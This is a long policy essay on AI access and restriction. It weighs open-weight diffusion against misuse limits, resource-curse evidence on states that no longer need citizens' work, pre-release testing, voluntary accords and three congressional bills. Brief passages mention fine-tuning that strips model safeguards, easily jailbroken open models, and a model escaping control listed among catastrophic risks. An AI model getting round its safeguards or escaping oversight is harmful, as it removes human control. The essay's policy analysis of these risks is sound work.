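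### If closed models already reach everyone

Diffusion needs cheap access, and closed models already have more than a billion users, many of whom pay nothing. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) argues that American AI should become the preferred platform for businesses and governments around the world, but does not ask companies to publish weights. July's open-weights letter also argues that America wins by diffusion, but closed models contribute to diffusion too.

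American businesses seem to manage with closed models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that open models accounted for 11% of companies' language model use, down from 19% a year earlier. Running a model privately can also cost more, as the Magdeburg hospital found.

Ding's work suggests two replies. When UBS asked him what basic AI skill looks like, he described a developer who takes an open-source model, trains it further on an industry's own data and shows how a company could use it. A student can learn to do this on an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Some closed models also allow further training, but only on terms set by the companies that own them. Ding also told The Wire China that diffusion slows when a few strong firms dominate a market without effective competition. Open-weight models add competition even if few businesses use them,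 because a company that raises the price of its closed model too far will lose customers to them.

The case for open weights is stronger abroad. Just Security points out that most universities, start-ups and governments can't afford to build their own frontier models, and many can't rely entirely on expensive closed ones. They adapt open models to local languages and laws instead. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads don't measure how much work people do with a model. But if America published no capable open-weight models, many of these users would build on Chinese ones, and America would lose some of the influence that B1 counts as strength.

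### If ordinary work doesn't need the dangerous abilities

A government could keep the most dangerous AI abilities from the public and still get most of the productivity gains. A customer-support agent doesn't need a model that can break into a bank's computers. The agents in Brynjolfsson's study became 15% more productive with a tool built on GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Fable's filters sent fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model at launch, so most customers presumably lost nothing.

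But 5% of sessions may account for much more than 5% of the value. Drug development is one of the most promising uses of AI, and Fable blocks much of it. Programming is even harder to separate from hacking, since both involve finding flaws in code. Tiered access helps large companies that can pass the vetting, but a start-up with three biologists may never apply.

Ding's history also suggests that an official or company deciding in advance which uses deserve the best models would probably choose badly. Early users of electricity cared most about lighting, and few could have predicted that the largest gains would come from rearranging factories. This is a good argument against approving uses one by one, but a weaker one against blocking a short list of clearly dangerous uses, since people would still be free to discover the rest.

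Some limits on AI may speed up its adoption. Ding told UBS that a single serious accident could turn the public against AI for years, and that more prudent regulation of nuclear power might have led some countries to use more of it. An attack that killed thousands of people with help from a public model would probably reduce adoption more than a filter that frustrates biologists.

### What B1 and B2 ask for

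The spread of electricity is a useful guide to the kind of distribution this argument supports. Many early electric factories generated their own power, but by the 1920s American factories bought most of their electricity from utilities. They could rebuild their businesses around electricity without controlling the power stations because the supply was cheap and reliable, and because regulators generally required utilities to serve customers in their area at approved prices.

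In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private utilities could choose their customers and saw little profit in running lines to the rest. The federal government then lent money to farmers' cooperatives, which built their own lines, and within about two decades nearly every farm was connected.

B1 and B2 both support wide access to capable AI at a price small firms can pay, from several competing suppliers, with enough training for ordinary workers to use it well. Access also has to be dependable, because a company won't reorganise its work around a model that officials can withdraw in an afternoon. The June order therefore probably harmed diffusion more than 18 days of lost use would suggest. Contracts could promise notice and a replacement model when a model is withdrawn.

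Like the cooperatives, open-weight models can serve users whom the main suppliers serve badly, such as hospitals that can't send records to an outside company, speakers of small languages, and countries that worry about being cut off. Most of these users can accept a model some months behind the frontier. B1 and B2 therefore give good reasons to keep capable open-weight models available, but little reason to publish the weights of the strongest ones.

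## What happens when a state no longer needs its citizens' work

The case for spreading AI through the economy depends on a government gaining when its people produce more. Premise B3 is that once AI does the work and generates the government's revenue, the government no longer gains in this way and will invest less in its citizens. No country has reached this point with AI, so most of the evidence comes from countries whose governments rely on oil revenue.

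### Why governments invest in people

A government that depends on taxes has a financial reason to make its citizens productive. Suppose an extra year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000. If the state taxes earnings at 30%, it gets back $15,000, which more than covers the cost. If AI can do most of what the pupil learned, the extra year might raise earnings by only $20,000, and the state would get back $6,000. The state may still fund the extra year, but it would need a reason other than tax revenue.

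Productive citizens can also bargain. They can strike, emigrate or hide their income, so a government that needs their taxes has to keep enough of them content.

In *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, the June 2023 letter that is the source of B3, Andrew Ng worried that "a few decades from now" AI might leave many people unable to produce enough to justify a minimum wage. He wasn't sure what to do, but hoped that cheaper tools and wider training would let people keep earning and have a say in how their societies use AI.

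In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the worry to rich democracies. They expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff, then lay people off from the bottom up. As wages shrink, governments would rely more on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied on average 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching for that share to approach what oil states get from oil, about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

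Drago and Laine propose three remedies, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. The first is to build defences against AI-assisted attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting old software. They think a large attack would lead governments to centralise AI, so they treat preventing misuse as part of the case for distributing AI. The second is to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them and, later, AI that answers to individual users. The third is to strengthen democratic institutions before the pressure on them grows.

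### What oil did to democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, made the first careful statistical test of the idea behind the analogy. He used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to check whether countries with large fuel exports relative to their economies were less democratic five years later. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's earlier level of democracy. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Angola lost about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10.

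The harm was greater in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by almost one point if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross also found that exports of food and other crops did not have this effect, which is the result that bears most directly on B3. If exporting raw materials were itself the problem, crops should have done similar damage. But farming employs many people, who receive much of the money, while an oilfield employs few and the money goes to the government.

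The evidence on how oil does its damage is thinner. Ross found some support for three explanations:

- Oil governments can keep taxes low and buy off opponents.
- They can spend more on the army and police.
- Fewer of their people move into the industrial and service jobs that would give them bargaining power.

But allowing for taxes shrank oil's apparent effect by only 17%, and allowing for military spending shrank it by 6%. His tax measure also combined taxes on people and companies, so we can't use it to judge whether a government funded by a few AI companies would behave like one funded by oil.

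#### Haber and Menaldo's challenge

Countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, and some of those differences might explain both their reliance on oil and their lack of democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past. If oil harms democracy, Venezuela, for example, should have become less democratic as its oil income rose. In data from 1800 to 2006, they found no such general pattern. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they judged that 45 had benefited or been unaffected. Ross also reports, in a footnote to his original article, that the effect of oil stops being statistically significant when he makes a similar comparison within countries.

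Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s but a pronounced curse from about 1980. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and the money started going to the state. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at about the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

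Andersen and Ross also objected to the count of 45 countries because Haber and Menaldo had not compared oil states with countries without oil. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic over the period, but countries without oil made much more progress.

Missing data also caused some of the disagreement. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, and most researchers drop any record with a gap, so their samples contain too few dictatorships. Lall, in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, filled each gap with several plausible values and reran seven studies. The results mostly converged on a curse that began with the nationalisations. But the same method undermined Ross's 2001 finding, so the case for the curse now depends on the later work.

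The timing fits B3 well. Oil did little harm to democracy while foreign companies took the profits, and more harm once rulers had an income that didn't depend on their people. But a pattern that appears in only one period might have some other cause. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the curse may exist only at certain times and places, and point out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources while remaining democratic. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled existing studies and found that oil tends to go with less democracy, though the link varies considerably between regions and with a country's institutions.

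#### Neglect and repression

Most of these studies measure democracy, whereas B3 is about investment in people, and the two don't always rise or fall together. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, looked at countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. On average, their incomes and education levels rose and fewer infants died, but their institutions became less democratic.

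Governments included in the average made very different choices. The Intelligence Curse cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money, the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

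Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and put it down with cheap drones. That is speculative, but if fear of revolt is what made Oman's ruler generous, it matters a lot whether AI removes that fear.

The record on oil therefore gives B3 only partial support. An independent income seems to help rulers avoid sharing power, at least since the 1970s. Whether they also neglect their people depends on what else they have to worry about.

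### Norway

Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, long before companies found a major oilfield in its waters in 1969. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom The Intelligence Curse quotes, adds that the civil service and courts worked well, there was little corruption, and the press watched the government closely. He thinks it is hard to say how far other countries could copy the result.

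Those institutions then decided how to use the oil money. Parliament set up a state oil company in 1972 and taxed private ones heavily. In 1990 it created a fund to invest the surplus, nearly all of it abroad. Since 2001 a guideline has normally limited withdrawals to the fund's expected return, so that ministers can't simply spend the oil money before an election. By 2025 the fund held over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

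Other countries' experience suggests that Norway was not just lucky. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of 12 countries that found oil with an artificial twin built from data on similar countries. Most became less democratic than their twins, but those that were already quite democratic did not. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, in which oil discoveries helped leaders stay in power only where democracy was weak.

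This supports B3's critics, but Norway is an imperfect test. About 70% of the government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and most adults work and pay tax. Oil added to what Norwegians produced without replacing it. Norway shows that a strong democracy can manage a windfall while it still needs its citizens' work, but no democracy has yet been tested without that need.

Kuwait may be a closer comparison. Foreigners do most of the work in its private sector. The state employs most working citizens and provides citizens with free health care and education. They live well, but when the emir suspended the elected parliament in May 2024 for up to four years, they had little economic leverage to get it back.

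### Why access may not keep work valuable

Ng wants to give everyone AI so that people can keep producing value. But if AI does the work better than people can, access to it won't make their work worth paying for.

If an AI model produces $500 worth of work a day alone and $620 when a bookkeeper catches its mistakes, an employer would pay the bookkeeper up to $120 a day. With a better model that produces $900 alone and $920 with the bookkeeper's help, that limit falls to $20. With one that produces $1,000 either way, it falls to zero. If checking slows the model down, the employer would lose money by using the bookkeeper, even for free.

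The most an employer will pay is what the worker and the AI produce together, minus what the AI produces alone. In this example, joint output rose from $620 to $1,000 while the maximum wage fell from $120 to zero. Productivity experiments usually compare workers who have AI with workers who don't. They show that AI helps people do more, but they don't measure what an employer would lose by dismissing the worker and keeping the AI.

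The bookkeeper could quit, download an equally good open-weight model and offer bookkeeping to the public, but customers could download the model too. Competition would push the price of bookkeeping down towards the cost of running the model, and most of that money would go to the owners of the chips and the power supply, which remain scarce. Publishing the weights would therefore give the bookkeeper control of a model but little income from it.

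A shortage of chips could soften this. If chips are scarce, their owners may use them for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people, even where AI would do it better. Economists call this comparative advantage. It keeps people employed but doesn't guarantee a decent wage, because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have AI do the same job. Drago and Laine cite an argument by the economist Matthew Barnett that this cost could fall below what a person needs to live on.

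Some tasks may also stay beyond AI. Drago and Laine also cite modelling by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over all tasks. In another scenario, automation advances quickly and then stalls, and wages fall sharply but later recover. How bad things get depends on whether AI can eventually do nearly everything, including physical work.

This is a difficulty for the argument for distribution. Wide access helps most while people still add something to what AI can do, as the bookkeeper did at $120 a day. B3 becomes most worrying once people no longer add anything, and by then access does little to change that.

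### Other ways to keep citizens' leverage

#### Tools that need a person

Developers could build AI that makes human skill more useful, as Drago and Laine recommend. For the bookkeeper, this might be a model that flags odd transactions and leaves the investigation to someone who knows the client. Such a model would make the gap between $500 and $620 last longer.

The gap between what AI can do and what the job requires seems unlikely to last. Employers save the most money by closing it, and a record of the bookkeeper's corrections would be excellent training data for the next model. People may always prefer human teachers or nurses, but The Intelligence Curse points out that someone still has to pay them. Parents need an income to hire a teacher, or the state needs a reason to fund the school.

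#### Owning capital or compute

If the returns go to the owners of chips, power stations and AI companies, citizens could own some of those assets. At a 3% return, one citizen's notional share of Norway's oil fund would yield about $9,000 a year. A similar fund that held AI companies and data centres would pay more as AI took over more of the economy, which is when people would need the money.

Much depends on who controls the payments. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Alaskans could at least vote the governor out. A state-controlled fund also gives the state an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, which is the danger described in B3. Shares that people hold in their own names would probably be safer,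 though they would also depend on the courts for protection.

Companies' promises to share their profits look even weaker. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns so that any profit above the cap would go to the world, but by 2025 it was restructuring to remove the cap.

#### Votes and laws

Democracies already spend heavily on people who no longer work. Pensioners vote, and workers expect to be old one day, so governments give pensioners money and medical care that they will never repay in taxes. This counts against a crude version of B3, in which governments care only about output. A population living on AI dividends could vote for larger dividends, much as pensioners vote for larger pensions.

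Drago and Laine think institutions would not last on their own, because the people who control AI would have a constant incentive to weaken them and ordinary people would lose bargaining power each year. Nobody knows how long an established democracy would survive under that pressure, but citizens will find it easier to get legal protections while employers and governments still need their work.

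### What B3 adds to national security

A state that no longer needs its citizens' work could neglect them and stay powerful, so most of the harm in B3 is a matter of justice and liberty. Those are good enough reasons to avoid it, and calling them national security concerns doesn't strengthen the case.

Security concerns could make the neglect worse. The Intelligence Curse describes work by MacInnes and colleagues on how military competition limits the kinds of society that can survive. Bronze was scarce, so it equipped only a small elite of chariot warriors, who dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. If AI is more like bronze, a country that spends its money on chips may defeat one that spends it on schools and pensions.

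Economic growth may weaken that pressure. If AI made an economy ten times larger, a standard of living that costs 20% of output to provide today would cost 2%. A country could afford this and still compete. Drago and Laine reply that rivalry between states and human greed have no natural limit, so a government might be unwilling to spend even the 2%.

One of the real security threats B3 identifies is domestic conflict. Lei and Michaels, in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, found that these discoveries raised the incidence of internal armed conflict by about 5 to 8 percentage points, and by more in countries with a recent history of wars or coups. The comparison with AI is loose, because rebels can sell the oil from a captured oilfield but would need power, spare parts and technicians to use a captured data centre. But people with no income or political influence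 may fight for other reasons.

Governments could also neglect their people too early. It takes nearly 20 years to turn a child starting school into an engineer. If a government cuts education because it expects AI to do all the engineering, and the forecast is wrong, it could not make up the shortage of engineers for a generation. In the meantime, the country would be weaker in the way B1 describes.

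The last threat is that the AI might stop working. An enemy might bomb the data centres, cut their power or corrupt the models, and a country whose people had forgotten how to run its hospitals and power grid would be in serious trouble. The US Naval Academy faced a small version of this problem after it stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars because GPS was so much better. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. However, only some of the population would need to keep such skills alive, so this threat would not by itself persuade a government to look after everyone else.

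## Weighing the two arguments by kind of misuse

Premise A5 is that limits on powerful AI do a nation less harm than they prevent. This could be true for one kind of misuse and false for another, because fields differ in how easily refused users can find substitutes and in how much honest users lose. A simple rule helps show which of these differences matter most.

### A rule for when to restrict

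The rule is to restrict access to an AI capability when

(1 − s) × d × H > V + D + K

The left side is the harm a limit prevents in a month, and the right side is the loss it causes in the same month.

- H is the harm that misusers would do in a month if everyone had access.
- s is the share of misusers who can substitute, meaning that they can do the same damage with another model or with no AI at all.
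- d is the share of the remaining misuse that oversight stops.
- V is the output that honest users lose.
- D is the defence lost because defenders don't have the tool.
- K is the cost of concentrated power, such as a company blocking its rivals or an official cutting off a critic.

The numbers in this table are invented and the units are arbitrary. They show how the rule works and which assumptions change the answer, but they are not estimates of real harm.

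| Misuse | H | s | d | Harm averted | Cost (V + D + K) | The limit pays if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Biology, narrow limit | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 720 | 50 | 0.94 |
| Hacking | 200 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 0.3 |
| Hacking, with tiered access | 200 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 0.7 |

#### Disinformation

Propagandists can easily replace a closed model, as CopyCop did when it switched to Llama, so s is high, at 0.8. The limit averts (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units of harm, but its drawbacks total 30. Even if better monitoring stopped every propagandist who couldn't switch, the limit would avert only 20 units, still less than 30.

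The limit would start to do more good than harm if s fell below 0.4, meaning that most propagandists had no adequate substitute. That might happen if only the strongest models could build an audience by running thousands of believable accounts. It is very unlikely for writing articles, because a model on a laptop can do that.

#### Biology

The limit here covers only a short list of abilities useful for making weapons and leaves most of biology unrestricted. It prevents 720 units of harm at a loss of 50. H is an average over many months, most of which would pass without an attack. It could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of an attack that does a million units of harm.

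H is also the most doubtful number, since the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from using AI. But the limit would still be worthwhile if H were 70, so the guess of 1,000 could be about 14 times too high without changing the answer.

The result is more sensitive to open-weight releases. An s of 0.1 applies when no downloadable model has the dangerous ability. If someone released one and s rose to 0.95, the limit on closed models would avert only 40 units and would do more harm than good.

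#### Hacking

The two arguments are most evenly balanced for hacking. A limit averts 60 units of harm but causes 70, which we can suppose consists of 15 from lost output, 45 from weaker defence and 10 from concentrated power. Weaker defence is the largest item because defenders use the same models as attackers. If tiered access cuts that harm from 45 to 5, the total falls to 30 and the limit averts more harm than it causes.

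The limit is worthwhile only while the vetting works. If criminals got in through stolen or resold accounts and d fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the limit would avert 30 units, exactly equal to the losses it causes.

The limit also helps only for a while, because open-weight models catch up. Suppose s starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 a month. The limit gains 30 units in the first month, 20 in the second and 10 in the third, and breaks even in the fourth. If it stays in place for another three months, it loses 10, 20 and 30, cancelling its earlier gains. A limit on hacking abilities should therefore expire on a set date unless somebody makes the case for keeping it. A stronger closed model would restart the period of gains, but only for the abilities it adds.

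### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses average harm, which is hard to estimate when harm is fat-tailed, meaning that most of it comes from rare disasters. In the biology example, there is about an 89% chance of seeing no attack in ten years. Someone who estimated H from that record would put it at zero, even though ten years without an attack is weak evidence about the average.

The rule also weighs a limit one month at a time, although publishing weights is permanent and a developer who publishes at once cannot impose a limit later. Suppose H for a new hacking model is equally likely to be 100 or 300. The average is 200, so without tiered access the rule recommends no limit, since a limit would lose a net 10 units a month. But suppose one month of monitored use would reveal the true figure. If H turned out to be 100, the developer could then publish the weights. If it were 300, keeping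 the limit would avert 90 units and lose 70, a net gain of 20 a month. Waiting therefore loses 10 units on average in the first month and gains 10 on average in each later month that the limit holds, so it comes out ahead from the third month.

Concentrated power can be just as hard to reverse. Even with a K of 10, there might be a small chance that a few people use AI to take over a country permanently, so caution about rare and permanent disasters supports both arguments.

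Some of the losses are also hard to measure. V includes drugs never developed and companies never founded. K has no natural unit, so a supporter of limits may put it at 5 while a critic puts it at 500. The AI companies hold most of the data needed to estimate H and d.

### Testing open and closed models before release

Tiered access changed the conclusion about hacking by reducing the drawbacks of limiting access. Several other arrangements also try to combine broad use with central checks, and most of them rely on someone testing models before release.

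Testing bears on A1 and B4 because it can show whether a particular model would help people do serious harm. Testing open-weight models can also reveal a dangerous ability while a limit could still work. The United States already does some of this testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has voluntary agreements with major developers to check models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release.

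An open-weight model needs a harsher test than a closed one, because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users weakened a model's safeguards by training it further for harmless purposes. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to imitate what an attacker might do with the weights. This copy was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and that result contributed to the decision to publish.

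Özcan and colleagues want all developers to publish weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable. The EU's voluntary code of practice already advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release.

One objection is that governments lack the staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a plan for mandatory assessments, points out that such a requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If the agency can't keep up with every release, it will have to approve models it has barely examined or delay them for months. This problem looks solvable, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. The institute suggests that with so few, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

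Foreign developers are a harder problem. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An American test can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. At most, testers can warn hospitals and power companies about what attackers will soon be able to download.

### The June executive order and the September accord

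President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up early testing without a new law. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive.

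The order strengthens A2 because officials see a model before the public does. It should also reduce the loss of defence, since developers and the government may choose trusted partners to receive a model early and protect critical infrastructure. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) also describe plans to give state and local authorities wider access to defensive AI tools. Small public bodies badly need this help because programmes for selected partners tend to miss them.

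The voluntary scheme does not appear to have replaced cruder methods so far. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Fable offline with an export-control letter. The staged release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later was closer to what the order describes.

But that release also showed the main problem with a voluntary scheme, which is that a company has no formal decision to appeal. A published law could apply the same pressure with clearer limits.

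In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a further voluntary accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

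Outside auditors are a better answer to A4 than a company's account of itself. But nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, and the accord covers only its six members. Amazon, which published the leading American open-weight model on 1 December, is not one of them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and government-set safety standards.

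### The three bills in Congress

Three proposals would make such checks law, though Congress has passed none of them. They bear mainly on A4, because they would determine who can stop a model and on what grounds. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

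#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act comes close to writing A5 into law. Under the July version, the largest developers would have to hire government-licensed private verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious crimes by a poorly supervised model, or a model escaping control. Disinformation is not on the list, which is consistent with the rule's result.

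Help with weapons counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", which amounts to a test of marginal risk. The test is sensible for a single model, but it could create a loophole. Once one open-weight model provides some dangerous help, every later developer can argue that its own model adds no marginal risk.

The July version would also have improved on the way the government withdrew Fable. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. The developer could get a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the suspension. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

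These protections have gaps. The restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days, so similar restrictions could begin and end under a single provisional order. The bill would make such orders the only federal means of restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but an official might still restrict the model under export law by citing a different reason, such as use by a foreign army.

Supporters like the bill's reliance on private verifiers. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argues that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with a technology that changes too fast for any fixed rules. However, developers would choose and pay the firms that judge them, as banks once paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. The bill partly recognises this danger by requiring a yearly report on the verifiers' independence.

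Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the market would take years to set up, and that the July version let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version also required verifiers only for companies that had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A smaller company that caught up cheaply through distillation could publish a very capable model without a verifier.

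#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies, saying Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

Approval before release suits open-weight models particularly well, because nobody can stop them after release. But an official who grants licences can also delay a company for political reasons. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. That would be an improvement if the bill brought published criteria and a right of appeal, but much less of one if it only gave officials firmer legal ground for the same private negotiations.

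#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties, as Maloy is a Republican. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises strong government oversight, due process, and civil penalties for companies that break the rules.

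The bill would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Of the arrangements described here, this best addresses the fear of AI-enabled coups, in which the danger comes from insiders with a model nobody else has seen. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to stay involved in the work, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

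They emphasise one weakness, which is that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models lag the closed frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability, so they could catch up about three times before then. The commerce secretary, however, would get the power to halt models almost immediately, so for over a year the government could have this emergency power without most of the standards meant to guide it. Government evaluators would be independent of the companies, but not of an administration that wanted to misuse that power.

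### Publishing weights after a delay

Companies could also keep a model closed while it is among the strongest and publish the weights later. This serves B1 and B2, because hospitals, universities and small firms would get capable models that nobody could withdraw. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes persuading companies to do this by offering them an exemption from some antitrust rules. The leading laboratories want Congress to grant such an exemption so that they can cooperate against threats, including distillation. Any laboratory that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

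The hacking example suggests this would be safe once s passes 0.7, when most misusers already have a substitute and the limit does more harm than it prevents. A company that publishes a model no stronger than what people can already download adds little danger. It would also give users an alternative to Chinese models, which are much easier to jailbreak according to tests the Manhattan Institute cites. A regular release schedule would help too, since developers can't plan a product around releases that may stop.

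A release schedule works badly for biological misuse. If no open-weight model can help design a virus, s stays low however many months pass, and the planned release might itself raise it. The evaluators would therefore need the power to cancel a release. The exchange might also increase K, because it would let a few powerful rivals cooperate more closely in return for releasing models that no longer earned them much.

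### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open models

Developers can try to build open-weight models that never learn the most dangerous material. If this worked, it would support A3, because a user refused by a closed model could download an open one and still lack the dangerous ability. This matters most in biology, where one published model with that ability could undo the limits on all the closed ones.

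Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models did as well as others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the knowledge during further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, whereas ordinary trained refusals are far easier to remove.

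But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also tiny by today's standards, and a much stronger model might work out the missing facts from the other biology it had learned. The method looks less promising for preventing hacking, because a model that can't recognise a security flaw will also be worse at writing safe software.

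Every leading developer of open-weight models would have to take part, including the Chinese ones. That is less hopeless for biology than for other kinds of misuse, because an engineered virus could spread to China as easily as anywhere else. Legitimate virologists would lose a tool they could run privately, but vetted access to a closed model could meet much of their need.

### Public computing power and a research commons

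The public could learn more about the strongest models from independent research without getting the weights. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that the laboratories now decide which outside researchers get access, what they may study and how much they may publish. They propose permanent research institutions, funded by governments, companies and philanthropists, that would work at the frontier of AI on the public's behalf. Trusted researchers could examine a model's internal workings under secure conditions, and the institutions would share what they learned when it was safe.

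This is mainly an answer to A4. Legislators now get most of their technical advice about regulating the companies from the companies themselves. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with nuclear weapons, where the designs stayed secret but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge the government's policies. Public data centres could also serve B2 by letting universities and small firms run open-weight models too large for their own machines.

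The United States made a modest start in January 2024, when the National Science Foundation launched a pilot that gives researchers computing power, data and models, though far less computing power than a frontier laboratory has. Britain's AISI is better evidence that a public body can keep up with the technology, and it does so without training frontier models itself.

The most serious objection, which Asawa and Gonzalez raise themselves, is that some of today's frontier laboratories began with similar public-spirited aims, then took on private investors because the research cost so much. Asawa and Gonzalez hope that permanent backing would prevent this from happening again, but a government that paid for an institution's computing power could threaten to stop paying. An institution that only studied other people's models would be much cheaper to run. However, it would need a legal right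 of access, or a company could shut it out after an embarrassing finding.
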